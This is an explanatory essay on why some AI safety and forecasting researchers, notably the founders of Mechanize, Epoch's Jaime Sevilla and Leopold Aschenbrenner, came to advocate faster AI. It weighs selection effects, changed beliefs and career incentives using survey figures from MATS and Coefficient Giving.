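# Why some AI safety and forecasting researchers came to advocate faster AI

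## Who moved from AI safety and forecasting to speeding up AI?

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts on goals its makers never intended. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. AI forecasting is a smaller, related field, in which forecasters estimate when AGI or some other milestone will arrive (their "timelines") and how fast things would change afterwards. Both fields drew many of their people and much of their money from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. One of the main funders is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

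Many people go into AI safety and forecasting because they worry about AI, and a good number want it to advance more slowly. A few have come to argue that it should advance faster. In 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI, a forecasting nonprofit, founded a company that sells training material to AI labs and aims to automate the whole economy. Epoch's director stayed but said that he too wanted AI sooner. In 2024, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff published a long essay on the approach of AGI and opened an investment fund to bet on it. An acceleration advocate is someone who argues publicly that AI should advance faster, or who founds or funds work intended to speed it up. Some of these people fit that definition much better than others.

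### What a forecast is good for

To forecast AI progress, researchers often record how much computing power each notable AI system took to train, extend the trend, and ask how long the supply of money, electricity and chips could sustain it. Somebody who fears AGI can use the result to estimate how long governments have to write rules, or whether a ten-year research programme on safety would finish in time. The head of an AI lab can use the same forecast to decide how many chips to order, and an investor can use it to decide which shares to buy. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, has pointed out that *AI 2027*, a scenario written as a warning, and *Situational Awareness*, the essay by the former OpenAI employee, both rely heavily on Epoch's work, though they are very different and he disagrees with both.

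The overlap is even closer with evaluations. An evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. Safety researchers build them to find out whether a model has acquired a dangerous ability. They need a task, a setting in which the model can attempt it, and a way to grade the attempt. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated workplace or task in which a model learns from grades on its attempts, has the same parts. People report the grade after an evaluation, whereas in training, engineers use it to update the model so that whatever earned a high grade becomes more likely next time.

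In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a warning from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Ngo observed in December 2024 that people who feared AI systems doing AI research by themselves were responding by publishing evaluations of that ability and raising awareness of it inside the labs. He said someone who wanted to automate AI research would do much the same. Ngo later added that researchers at the labs describe evaluations as a serious bottleneck, which would make anyone who supplies good ones useful to the labs, whatever their motives.

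### Epoch AI

Seven people founded Epoch AI in the spring of 2022, with Sevilla as director and Tamay Besiroglu as associate director. Besiroglu had already worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied catastrophic risks, led strategy at the forecasting platform Metaculus, and done research at MIT. *Announcing Epoch* gave the founders' purpose as clarifying when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They hoped to inform the strategy of grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers. A footnote cited an argument by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, that the speed of AI's takeoff matters a great deal for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The announcement took no position on whether AI should come sooner or later.

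Their first well-known product was a history of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. They gathered figures for more than a hundred machine learning systems and released the data free, with an interactive chart. *The Economist*, the OECD and the website Our World in Data all used it. Anson Ho, another of the founders, wrote guides to two existing forecasting models. One was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with the human brain and other biological yardsticks. The group planned to feed the trends they measured into forecasting models, which would also help them choose what to measure, and they began working on benchmarks later.

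Epoch had close ties to the funders of AI safety from the start. Its founders named Open Philanthropy as a collaborator and one of that organisation's researchers, Tom Davidson, as an adviser. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in EA, acted as fiscal sponsor. According to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, the organisation had thirteen staff, equal to nine full-time posts, and had received $1.96 million through an Open Philanthropy grant. It was seeking another $6.07 million for October 2023 to September 2025, and told prospective donors that it wanted to enable "better governance" of the economic transition that advanced AI would bring. People still disagree about whether that made Epoch a safety organisation. Three of its people announced their own company before the period covered by that funding request had ended, and this timing matters to the quarrel that followed.

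### Mechanize

Besiroglu founded the company, Mechanize, with two Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, published on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build virtual workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They wrote that most of AI's economic value was out of reach because current models were unreliable, handled long tasks badly and could not carry out long-term plans. Models would train on simulated jobs to improve. To show the size of the potential market, the founders cited total wages of about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. They expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work, and less from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase for the hope that AI will matter mainly as a brilliant researcher.

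The founders of Mechanize expected the automation of labour to produce explosive growth and great abundance, and their stated vision at launch was "to realize this potential as soon as possible". Two months after the launch, at an event in San Francisco, Besiroglu again said that he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which relayed the remark from the *New York Times*. These statements make the founders acceleration advocates under the definition given above.

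Mechanize says on its website that it makes RL environments and that its customers are the top AI labs. In one of these environments, a lab gives its model an objective, such as adding a feature to a program, reorganising old code or finding a bug. The environment includes a way to grade the result, and the lab uses the grades as rewards during training. Mechanize does not train models itself and does not plan to sell anything to the public. It began with software engineering, but its stated long-term goal is "all valuable work in the economy".

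Mechanize promotes its training environments as realistic. Its founders thought existing environments were too limited to teach general skills because they lacked internet access, proper software tools and other agents to work with, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. They proposed combining recordings of people at work with reinforcement learning in richer simulated offices, eventually producing a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a team as a new employee does. The company also publishes tests, so its three founders, who used to measure AI progress for a nonprofit, were still partly doing that work. In May 2026 it released GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance games console, according to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Besiroglu was chief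 executive by then. He has worked at Google DeepMind since August 2026, following a deal between Google and Mechanize, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which cites his LinkedIn profile.

### The reaction of April 2025

People who worry about AI reacted badly to the announcement. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor", and that another user took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding the labs all along. It did not help that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at the nonprofit for another month or so after announcing the company, though Barnett had already left.

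Others cared more about the aim itself than about loyalty. In replies that thezvi collected, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said he greatly respected the founders' work at Epoch but predicted that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people and would contribute directly to a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, asked what plan the founders had for gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as the economy and the state no longer depend on them. He thought rushing to full automation without such a plan was about as wise as rushing to superintelligence without a plan for alignment.

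Ngo's criticism has lasted longest. He found it jarring that people known for evaluations would use their work on public goods to move into acceleration. After Besiroglu told him that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community, Ngo softened the claim, writing that they had gained enough from dealing with that community for his point to stand. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, agreed with Besiroglu's account. He said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never struck him as opposed to acceleration, and he did not feel betrayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that they had clearly communicated safety priorities online, citing a sentence in which Sevilla said that he took AI risks seriously. That is fair evidence of how Sevilla, Epoch's director, presented himself, but it does little to show what Barnett, Besiroglu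 or Erdil had led anyone to expect, because Sevilla was not one of the people who left.

Unlike some others on the safety side, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, welcomed a push towards specialised AI that does particular jobs, because he regarded general superintelligence as the real danger. Ngo replied that he had seldom heard a company pitch anything less specialised. The founders' own text supports Ngo. They had promised systems that could finish long tasks "that lack clear criteria for success", coordinate with others and change priorities when something went wrong, and those skills seem to apply to almost any job.

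The more serious allegation was that the founders had taken money meant for safety and were now using what it had paid for. Barnett denied this in the weeks after the launch. He said that Mechanize was a new entity with separate funding, that it did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs, and that as far as he knew, no grant that had paid his salary contained a condition about slowing AI down. One critic complained that the word "meaningful" gave him a lot of leeway, but the people who pressed him in that exchange produced no evidence that Mechanize had taken any such material from Epoch. Knowledge and reputation are harder to leave behind, and years of studying AI trends probably played some part in the decision to start the company.

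### Jaime Sevilla

Sevilla stayed at Epoch. On the day of the quarrel he wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development, so that people could benefit earlier, and that he worried more about concentration of power than about a violent AI takeover. He said he had become more sceptical of AI risk since helping to start Epoch. He wanted AI sooner partly because it might help his family and friends, a remark that drew more anger than the rest. Some readers first assumed that he was leaving for Mechanize too. He corrected them and said he had turned down chances to join major AI labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

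He holds an opinion much like that of the Mechanize founders but has stayed in his nonprofit job. He says that the opinion is his own and that Epoch employs people who disagree with him, so Epoch as a whole did not change sides. Of its seven founders, only Besiroglu went on to found Mechanize. Another, Lennart Heim, leads research on computing power and policy at RAND, the American policy institute.

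### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner had been more involved in effective altruism (EA) than anyone at Mechanize. According to a profile in Fortune, he was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at fifteen, co-founded its EA chapter and graduated first in his class at nineteen. As a student he interned at the Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre with close ties to EA, and wrote a paper there with the economist Philip Trammell. He then joined the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to EA causes, including research on AI governance. His colleagues there included William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in a fraud and the fund closed. There is no evidence that its staff knew about the fraud.

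In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice. He said the real reason was a memo in which he had told the company that its protection against foreign spies was badly inadequate. OpenAI denies that his security complaints led to his firing. Within weeks the heads of the Superalignment team had also left, and the team dissolved.

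Two months after his dismissal he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the steady gains from training AI systems with more data and computing power pointed to AGI and then to superintelligence, that only a few hundred people had noticed, and that the United States must not fall behind China. At the same time he launched an investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, which buys shares in the chip, infrastructure and power companies that he expects to gain from AI and bets against industries that might lose. A former governance researcher at OpenAI told the magazine that some people who fear an AI catastrophe "basically think he sold out". Another former colleague said that Aschenbrenner either no longer took the danger seriously or was arguably being disingenuous. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, saw the fund more charitably, as a way to get people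 in finance to listen to views that Aschenbrenner sincerely holds. Aschenbrenner declined to comment.

The two cases involve several of the same people. Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison invested in both Mechanize and Aschenbrenner's fund. Mechanize's backers also include Douglas, a former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed both Aschenbrenner and the Mechanize founders at length. None of this is improper, but the two best-known cases came from one small circle of investors and friends, so they should not count as two independent signs of a trend.

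### Faster AI, a national race and safety work inside a lab

The people in these stories, and others who have left safety nonprofits for the AI industry, hold at least three different positions, which critics often treat as one. Some advocate faster AI because they think the benefits should come sooner, and would think so even if no rival country existed. Some want one country to develop advanced AI before another, and might be happy with a slower pace if the rival slowed down too. Others join AI companies to work on safety. They may want the whole industry to slow down, and may have taken the job because the most advanced models are there.

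Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil belong to the first group, as does Sevilla, though he has argued for faster AI without starting a company to speed it up. Barnett accepts the description. He still considers himself an effective altruist in the senses that matter, and he rejects the names "sellout" and "traitor", which he regards as punishment for an honest disagreement. Besiroglu rejects being called a former member of the safety community. If he is right, "defector" is the wrong word for the Mechanize founders.

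Aschenbrenner is harder to classify, but he is best described as an advocate of America winning the AI race whose activities may also speed up AI. In 2023 he was doing safety work at OpenAI, and a year later he was arguing for an American lead. In the essay he calls his position "AGI realism" and contrasts it with both the "doomers" and the "e/accs", the online movement for unrestrained acceleration. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, worries that officials will conclude from the essay that America must accelerate at any cost, though he allows that Aschenbrenner might not believe this himself. A former strategist in the EA movement told Fortune that, at its size, Aschenbrenner's fund was "meaningfully providing capital" to AI. However, buying shares speeds up AI less directly than selling training environments to labs does, and Aschenbrenner has presented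 the fund as a bet on what will happen.

Few of the other people mentioned have a clear record of both working in AI safety or forecasting and promoting faster AI. Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster and governance researcher with deep ties to the safety field, became director of research at Aschenbrenner's fund, but moving into finance is not a public argument for faster AI. Avital Balwit went from the FTX Future Fund to Anthropic, where she is chief of staff to the chief executive. She has written that AGI may soon end her own employment, but predicting this is different from advocating faster AI. This list therefore leaves both out. The five people on it, four from one nonprofit and one from OpenAI, cannot show how common such moves are, especially since they drew attention because their moves caused controversy.

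Writers who have tried to account for these cases, including some of the people concerned, offer five main explanations.

- **Recruitment.** The field may have hired people who never shared its worries, in which case the apparent change of heart is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who enters a group and not by what happens to them inside it.
- **Changed beliefs.** Years spent studying AI progress may have persuaded them that the danger was smaller, or AGI further away, than they had once thought.
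- **Money and careers.** The AI boom offered people with their skills far more than a nonprofit could, which may have swayed their choices openly or, through motivated reasoning, their beliefs without their noticing.
- **Closeness to the work.** Daily contact with fast-improving models, and with the people who build them, may have made advancing AI look more attractive and more normal.
- **Inevitability.** They may have decided that AGI was coming whatever they did, so that holding back would achieve little and taking part might do some good.

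## Did the field recruit people who never shared its worries?

If the founders of Mechanize never worried much about AI, there is no change of heart to explain. On this view, they studied AI progress because it interested them, with funding from people who did worry, and the company they started in April 2025 fitted what they had thought all along. According to the selection explanation, this is most of what happened at Mechanize, and perhaps elsewhere. Testing that explanation requires knowing what people believed when they joined the field, which is hard to establish years later. The quarrel of April 2025 produced some evidence, although much of the argument was instead about what sort of organisation Epoch had been.

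### Was Epoch a safety organisation?

Many people outside Epoch assumed it was an AI safety organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz called it an "AI Safety organization" on his blog, thezvi, while describing Mechanize as a pivot away from its work. Epoch's main funder, Coefficient Giving, seems to have seen it similarly, even after the quarrel. In early 2026 Asya Bergal, who makes grants there to bring more people into the field, published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She named Epoch, alongside Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams, as one of the larger organisations doing technical or policy work on AI safety. She was giving her personal view and only wanted examples of places where people work, but she evidently thought Epoch belonged on the list.

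Epoch had encouraged this impression by writing about alignment and governance in its early announcements. It raised money on the effective altruism movement's online forum in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024, four months before Mechanize launched. A donor who read those appeals could reasonably have guessed that the people behind them were worried about AI, since people who raise money there to study AI usually do so because they are worried about it.

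Yet Epoch had promised to provide information. Its staff could measure training compute accurately, publish the data for free and improve the debate about governance while privately hoping that AGI would come soon. Sevilla has said that he wants a range of views at Epoch because it helps the group work out what will happen, which is a sensible policy for forecasters. If Epoch had hired only people who feared AGI, readers would have had good reason to distrust its forecasts. But a group that hires for a range of views will sometimes hire people who do not share its donors' worries.

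Habryka cited Sevilla's remark about taking AI risks seriously as evidence of Epoch's priorities. Sevilla made that remark only three months before Mechanize launched, so it cannot have influenced anyone who gave money to Epoch in 2022 or 2023.

Tao Lin's recollection that the three founders had never seemed opposed to acceleration is at least about the right people. Lin knew the safety field from the inside, and one of the people whose careers Bergal describes got his start when Lin offered him a teaching post at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp. He could therefore presumably recognize a committed safety researcher. But he was recalling old conversations after the company had launched, when it is easy to remember the hints that fit. Besiroglu also denies that the founders belonged to the safety community, but he has an interest in saying so, because they could not have betrayed a community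 they never joined. Nobody has pointed out a similar interest on Lin's part, so his account deserves more weight.

Not everybody in the field knew what the founders thought. Adam Scholl, who called the company's goal one of the most harmful he could think of, had to ask them whether they were unworried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) or had some other argument. The question was fair, since money meant for AI safety had supported them for years. That he had to ask suggests that nobody had made answering it a condition of the funding, at least in public.

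Both sides can be right. Epoch belonged to the safety field through its funding, its readers and many of its staff's friendships, but it did not require staff to share the field's fears. Donors who took those ties as a guarantee that the staff did share them were mistaken, though Epoch's appeals made that mistake easy.

### What the field screens for

The field selected first for interest in AGI, which brought in both people who feared it and people who were enthusiastic about it. In 2022, an employer like Epoch needed people who took seriously the possibility that AGI might arrive within decades, and who could model economic growth or computing power without deceiving themselves. Few people had both traits, and those traits are weak evidence of whether someone welcomes AGI. Someone who thinks AI could multiply economic output many times over has a strong reason to fear it and also a strong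 reason to want it. People who think AI is mostly hype have neither reason, and they seldom apply.

The best-documented selection process in the field is that of MATS, a fellowship that places aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. It shows what a large safety programme measures when it chooses people, though not how Barnett or Erdil got their jobs, because Epoch did its own hiring. According to an internal review by MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. A language model screened out the weakest applicants and scored the rest. The top 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, whose research groups ranked them.

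For applicants interested in experimental work, MATS calculated the score with a formula, which appears in MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The score for technical execution was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. It did not include concern about AI, so an engineer eager for AGI would score the same as an equally gifted one who dreaded it.

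MATS does care about motives, and its application form had another question meant to reveal them. Applicants ranked various risks from AI, and MATS gave them up to 100 points for agreeing with a reference ranking. Among the fifth of applicants who agreed least, 3.8% ended up on at least one research group's list, compared with 15.1% of the fifth who agreed most. But the scores of listed and unlisted applicants overlapped a lot. A randomly chosen listed applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unlisted one about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes, was barely better than chance, at about 53%.

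It is also unclear how much this has to do with worry. Applicants can learn which risks safety researchers rank highest by reading their work, and a well-read sceptic could reproduce the ranking without believing it. Strong applicants may simply have read more. The question probably screens out people who have never thought about the subject, which is useful, but it may not have screened out the founders of Mechanize, who had thought about it a great deal.

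When Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, described the ideal applicant some years ago, he included a "strong motivation" to reduce catastrophic risk. More recently, he has argued that leaders, people who work independently and people in jobs that need specialist safety knowledge should have "deep mission alignment", but that staff in finance, law or human resources need not. Forecasting is hard to place in this scheme because it takes specialist knowledge and a good deal of independence, but a training-compute estimate is right or wrong regardless of what the forecaster hopes for, so a manager has less reason to ask about those hopes.

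Later checks also tend to focus on the work. Fellows who wanted to stay on after one of the 2024 programmes needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and independent funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied. These checks can identify a promising researcher, but they give only indirect evidence of what the researcher wants.

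Even a programme that tried hard to judge applicants' motives would probably struggle. The same internal review found that all the information in an application explained at most about a quarter of the differences in mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. If an application reveals so little about a person's research a few months later, it is unlikely to reveal much about their views on AI in five years.

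### A worked example

A small unworried minority could supply most of the people who later work to speed up AI. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the field takes in 1,000 recruits, of whom 800 are worried about AI and 200 are not. Over the next several years, 2% of the worried recruits go on to speed up AI, perhaps because they change their minds or receive a very good offer. Among the unworried, who have fewer reasons to hold back, the figure is 20%. That makes 16 people from the first group and 40 from the second, and the unworried share of all cases is:

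40 ÷ (40 + 16) ≈ 71%

Recruits who never shared the field's worries made up a fifth of the intake but about 70% of those who later advocated faster AI. Even so, four out of five unworried recruits never did, so a manager who knew which recruits were unworried would still have been wrong to expect it of any one of them.

The result depends mostly on how far apart the two rates are. If the unworried were only twice as likely as the worried to make the move, at 4%, they would supply 8 of the 24 cases, and an explanation would mostly have to account for people who had been worried and stopped. Nobody has measured either rate or the size of the unworried group.

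Counting departures would not help much either. In the first version, 56 people out of 1,000 end up speeding up AI. The count would also be 56 if all 1,000 had joined worried and 5.6% of them had been talked out of it. To tell these histories apart, we need to know what people thought when they joined, which is why the dispute over what Lin remembers matters more than it may appear to.

### How many people leave to speed up AI?

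The well-known cases are a poor guide to how common the pattern is. After the Mechanize launch, Ben Landau-Taylor joked on X about a neighbour whose AI safety charities kept getting eaten by AI startups, so he had to go back to Open Philanthropy for a new one each time. The joke relies on a pattern that people feel they have noticed. But Kidd estimates that the field has between 2,000 and 4,000 full-time staff, so the five people on this report's list would be between one and three in every thousand. Three of the five also founded the same company together, so the list represents fewer than five independent decisions.

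The true number is certainly higher. Newspapers do not write about a junior researcher who quietly takes a job making models more capable, and many more people have passed through the field than work in it at any one time. Programmes that track their former participants provide better evidence, although even their numbers are less reliable than they look.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. Most of the remaining fifth were presumably studying, working in policy or doing something else. One alumnus described working as a postdoc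 on other topics and doing some thinking about alignment in their spare time.

MATS first published a capabilities figure of 7%, based on five people. It then found that two of them had not finished the programme by the cut-off date and two more had replied too late to be in the sample. Adding the late pair back would make the share three out of 74, or 4.1%, though MATS considers that number misleading because it leaves out other alumni who replied late. The correction looks reasonable, but decisions about four people cut the headline figure by a factor of five, so it is not very reliable.

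The evidence is weaker still because only one of the three remaining people was clearly doing capabilities work. MATS reported that this person was on the "Pretraining team at Anthropic", which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third was working at an incubator on "AI safety-boosting startups". The count may also be too low, because people on safety teams at the big AI companies generally list their work as alignment. Someone who believes that those companies endanger everyone might want to count them differently.

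In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the better-rated kinds more likely. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, but it also made models far more useful, which helped to start the commercial boom. On this view, no survey can cleanly divide jobs into safety and capabilities, since the same result may count as both. Kidd's statement seems too strong if it means that the difference never matters. A researcher who studies how models deceive people and an engineer who makes the next model larger may share an employer, but their aims differ, and an account of why people change sides has to distinguish them.

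The published figure also leaves out the alumni who did not reply, about 85 people if the 72 who did were 46% of the total. Those who had left the field probably had less reason to fill in a form about it. Nobody knows what share of the non-respondents worked in capabilities, but if it was 10%, the share for the whole group would be about 6%, over four times the published figure.

More recent figures from MATS cover more people but give less detail. Its 2025 advertisement for its ninth programme said that 80% of those who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security, including staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme repeated the figure of about 80% and gave a total of 446 fellows to date. Both are recruitment notices, and neither breaks down the other 20%. A separate survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123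 replies, but MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer and advised treating the results as an upper bound. The survey also grouped people by type of employer, so its results do not distinguish a safety researcher from a pretraining engineer at the same company.

In an online discussion, a commenter from MATS put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs at eight to one, based on career records collected over time. The comment gave no definitions. If the ratio is about right and 80% of alumni are in safety, then roughly 10% are in capabilities work, or about 45 of the 446 fellows. That is many more than the 2024 survey would suggest, and it is the best reason to think that little-known departures far outnumber the famous ones. But those 45 people are not necessarily advocates of acceleration. Many people take jobs training models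 without taking a public position on how fast AI should go, and some may hope to do safety work later.

On a cautious reading, between one in a hundred and one in ten of those who train in this part of the field go on to capabilities work, and far fewer argue for faster AI. MATS fellows have chosen a programme whose name and purpose are about safety, so the rate could easily be higher among forecasters, whose skills and interests tie them less closely to it. There is some evidence of this at Epoch, which listed thirteen staff in its 2022 report and, at roughly that size, later produced four of the five people on the list. This pattern seems to reflect something about Epoch, or about forecasting, more than about AI safety as a whole.

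### People who became more worried

People also move in the other direction, and the available evidence suggests that many more do. In 2023, Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked what had most influenced their careers. University groups were the most common answer, with 82 people listing them among their top four influences. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, was named by 66 people, and 37 named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In all, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

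Some of the people who told Bergal their stories felt little urgency about AI safety at first. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". He nearly accepted an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but decided to spend a year on safety internships instead, and now leads research at Google DeepMind. Adam Kaufman had thought since he was young that superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect it in his lifetime. He joined a student reading group at Harvard, became more alarmed as language models improved, and went to work at Redwood. Catherine Brewer argued about AI safety with friends at Oxford before it interested her, and now makes grants in AI governance. Among senior researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of the technology he had helped to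 create.

Bergal concedes that she picked her examples, and her survey has a further flaw for this purpose. Her team looked for people who work on catastrophic risks, partly through the organisations that recruit them, so the survey could not have included anyone who had drifted away from that work. The press coverage of Mechanize had the opposite problem, because it covered people who had left, and it covered far fewer people. Neither source can be used to estimate the rate at which people who know the arguments become more or less afraid.

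The survey also offers some evidence about selection. If a large part of the field came in through student groups, careers advice and essays about the danger of AI, most recruits probably had some worry when they arrived, and the unworried were a minority, as in the invented example. But respondents were naming what had moved them into a career, and someone can join a student group because the people in it are clever and the problems are interesting. Kaufman said that being around smart people who were planning careers in AI safety was probably necessary for him to consider one seriously. He ended up worried, but others might have gained friends and technical skills from the same experience and only a mild interest in the danger.

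### Who was sceptical before joining?

If the selection explanation is right, people who later worked to speed up AI should have been sceptical of the danger, or at least unmoved by it, when they entered the field. Showing that they were sceptical just before they left is not enough, because the same would be true of people who arrived frightened and changed their minds while working in the field.

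Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd for The Cognitive Revolution, was surprised by how little people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe had moved despite everything that had happened with the models, whether they had started out very worried or not worried at all. If beliefs are generally that stable, most people who favour faster AI today probably leaned that way from the beginning, which would support this explanation. But Labenz was describing an impression from conversations, and people who give interviews about their views may be the least likely to revise them.

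Besiroglu and Erdil fit the prediction best. Lin, who remembers them from years before the launch, recalls no change in their views, and Besiroglu's own account agrees. Besiroglu's time at the Future of Humanity Institute is only weak evidence that he once shared the field's worries, since an institute that studies catastrophic risk also attracts people who are simply interested in large questions about the future. The evidence lacks anything either man wrote when he entered the field, before 2022, that would settle the matter without relying on memory.

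Many people have pointed to later signs of scepticism. One listener who revisited Epoch's podcasts after Mechanize launched thought that Barnett and Erdil, by the last hour of a long debate with each other, were close to laughing at the traditional arguments for AI risk. After listening to Besiroglu and Erdil explain themselves to Dwarkesh Patel, Mowshowitz concluded on thezvi that, given what they believed, the decision to found Mechanize was "highly overdetermined". His view is useful because he disagreed with nearly all of those beliefs and still saw no need for a hidden motive. But the interview came out with the company in April 2025, so it shows what the founders believed then but not when they began to believe it.

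The selection explanation fits Barnett only in part. Before the launch he had argued openly against common views in the safety world, and people who followed his writing were less surprised than most. But he has also described changing his mind, which the explanation does not predict. It fits Sevilla even less well, because he has said that he helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he became sceptical later. Unless he misremembers his earlier views, selection cannot explain his case.

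Aschenbrenner is also a poor example of a recruit who never shared the field's worries. A paper he worked on as a student at the Global Priorities Institute takes existential risk seriously, and by 2023 he was at OpenAI working on how to control machines cleverer than people. The paper could be read as an early sign of a taste for speed, since it argues that faster economic growth may raise the risk of catastrophe for a while and still improve humanity's chances in the long run, because richer societies can afford to spend more on safety. But his later move to an investment fund can't be explained by saying that he had thought the problem imaginary all along and the field had failed to notice.

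## Did forecasting work change their minds about risk and timing?

Sevilla and Barnett both say that they came to favour faster AI after years of studying it. Epoch existed to gather evidence about AI, so it would be unsurprising if that evidence changed some of its researchers' minds. But it could have done so in several ways. They might have decided that AGI was further off, that it was less dangerous, or that a delay would not make it safer. They might also have found that they cared more than they had realised about the people who would die during a delay. A forecaster can learn about some of these things from data on chips and spending, but not all.

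### What they say changed

Sevilla has said little about his reasons. In April 2025 he wrote that he had grown more sceptical, but added that he had changed his mind often and that explaining every change in public took too much time. He did not name any findings that had changed his mind or say how worried he had been at the start, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from Epoch's research.

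He ended up thinking there was an even chance of nearly full automation by 2045, with large benefits by 2030. He put the probability that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15%, which is high for someone who wants AI sooner. He feared concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, and he thought AI would go better if it spread gradually as a general-purpose technology than if governments treated it as a weapon.

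In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (26 January 2026), Barnett wrote that he had spent several years on these questions and had come to side with those who favour acceleration. He now thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would not make extinction much less likely. Research could have led him to both of these empirical claims. But he had already raised a moral objection on the same forum, arguing that the usual case for delay rests more on a preference for the human species than on an impartial concern for welfare. In another online exchange, he conceded that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. He also said that he would reject the appeal to vast numbers of future people even if the risk were higher than he believes.

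The evidence on timing is better, because Erdil and Barnett discussed it before Mechanize existed. In a conversation Epoch released in early 2025, they compared their forecasts and how these had changed. Before Erdil looked into AI, he would have guessed that the economy was about 200 years away from growing 30% a year. Barnett would have said it would reach that rate late in the 21st century. In a written debate with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in November 2023, Erdil estimated that an AI that could do any remote job a person can do was 40 years away. By early 2025 he had cut that estimate to 30 years.

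Erdil told Barnett that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and, more importantly to him, about its revenue. In 2023 he had expected the leading labs to take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. OpenAI was now forecasting $100 billion by 2029, and he found that plausible. Barnett asked why he did not "update all the way", since someone who can predict that their next revision will move their AGI forecast earlier should make that revision now. Erdil replied that he had not revised his forecast often enough to show a bias.

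Both men came to expect AGI sooner than they once had. If their research made them keener on acceleration, it must have done so by changing their view of the danger or of what delay could achieve.

Besiroglu told Patel that he helped start Epoch partly out of frustration with bad arguments about where AI was going, and that this frustration still motivated him. He describes no change of mind, and he evidently disagreed with much of what people were saying about AI before Epoch had produced any research. This fits the selection explanation better than the idea that forecasting work changed his views.

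### Why Erdil and Besiroglu expected a long wait

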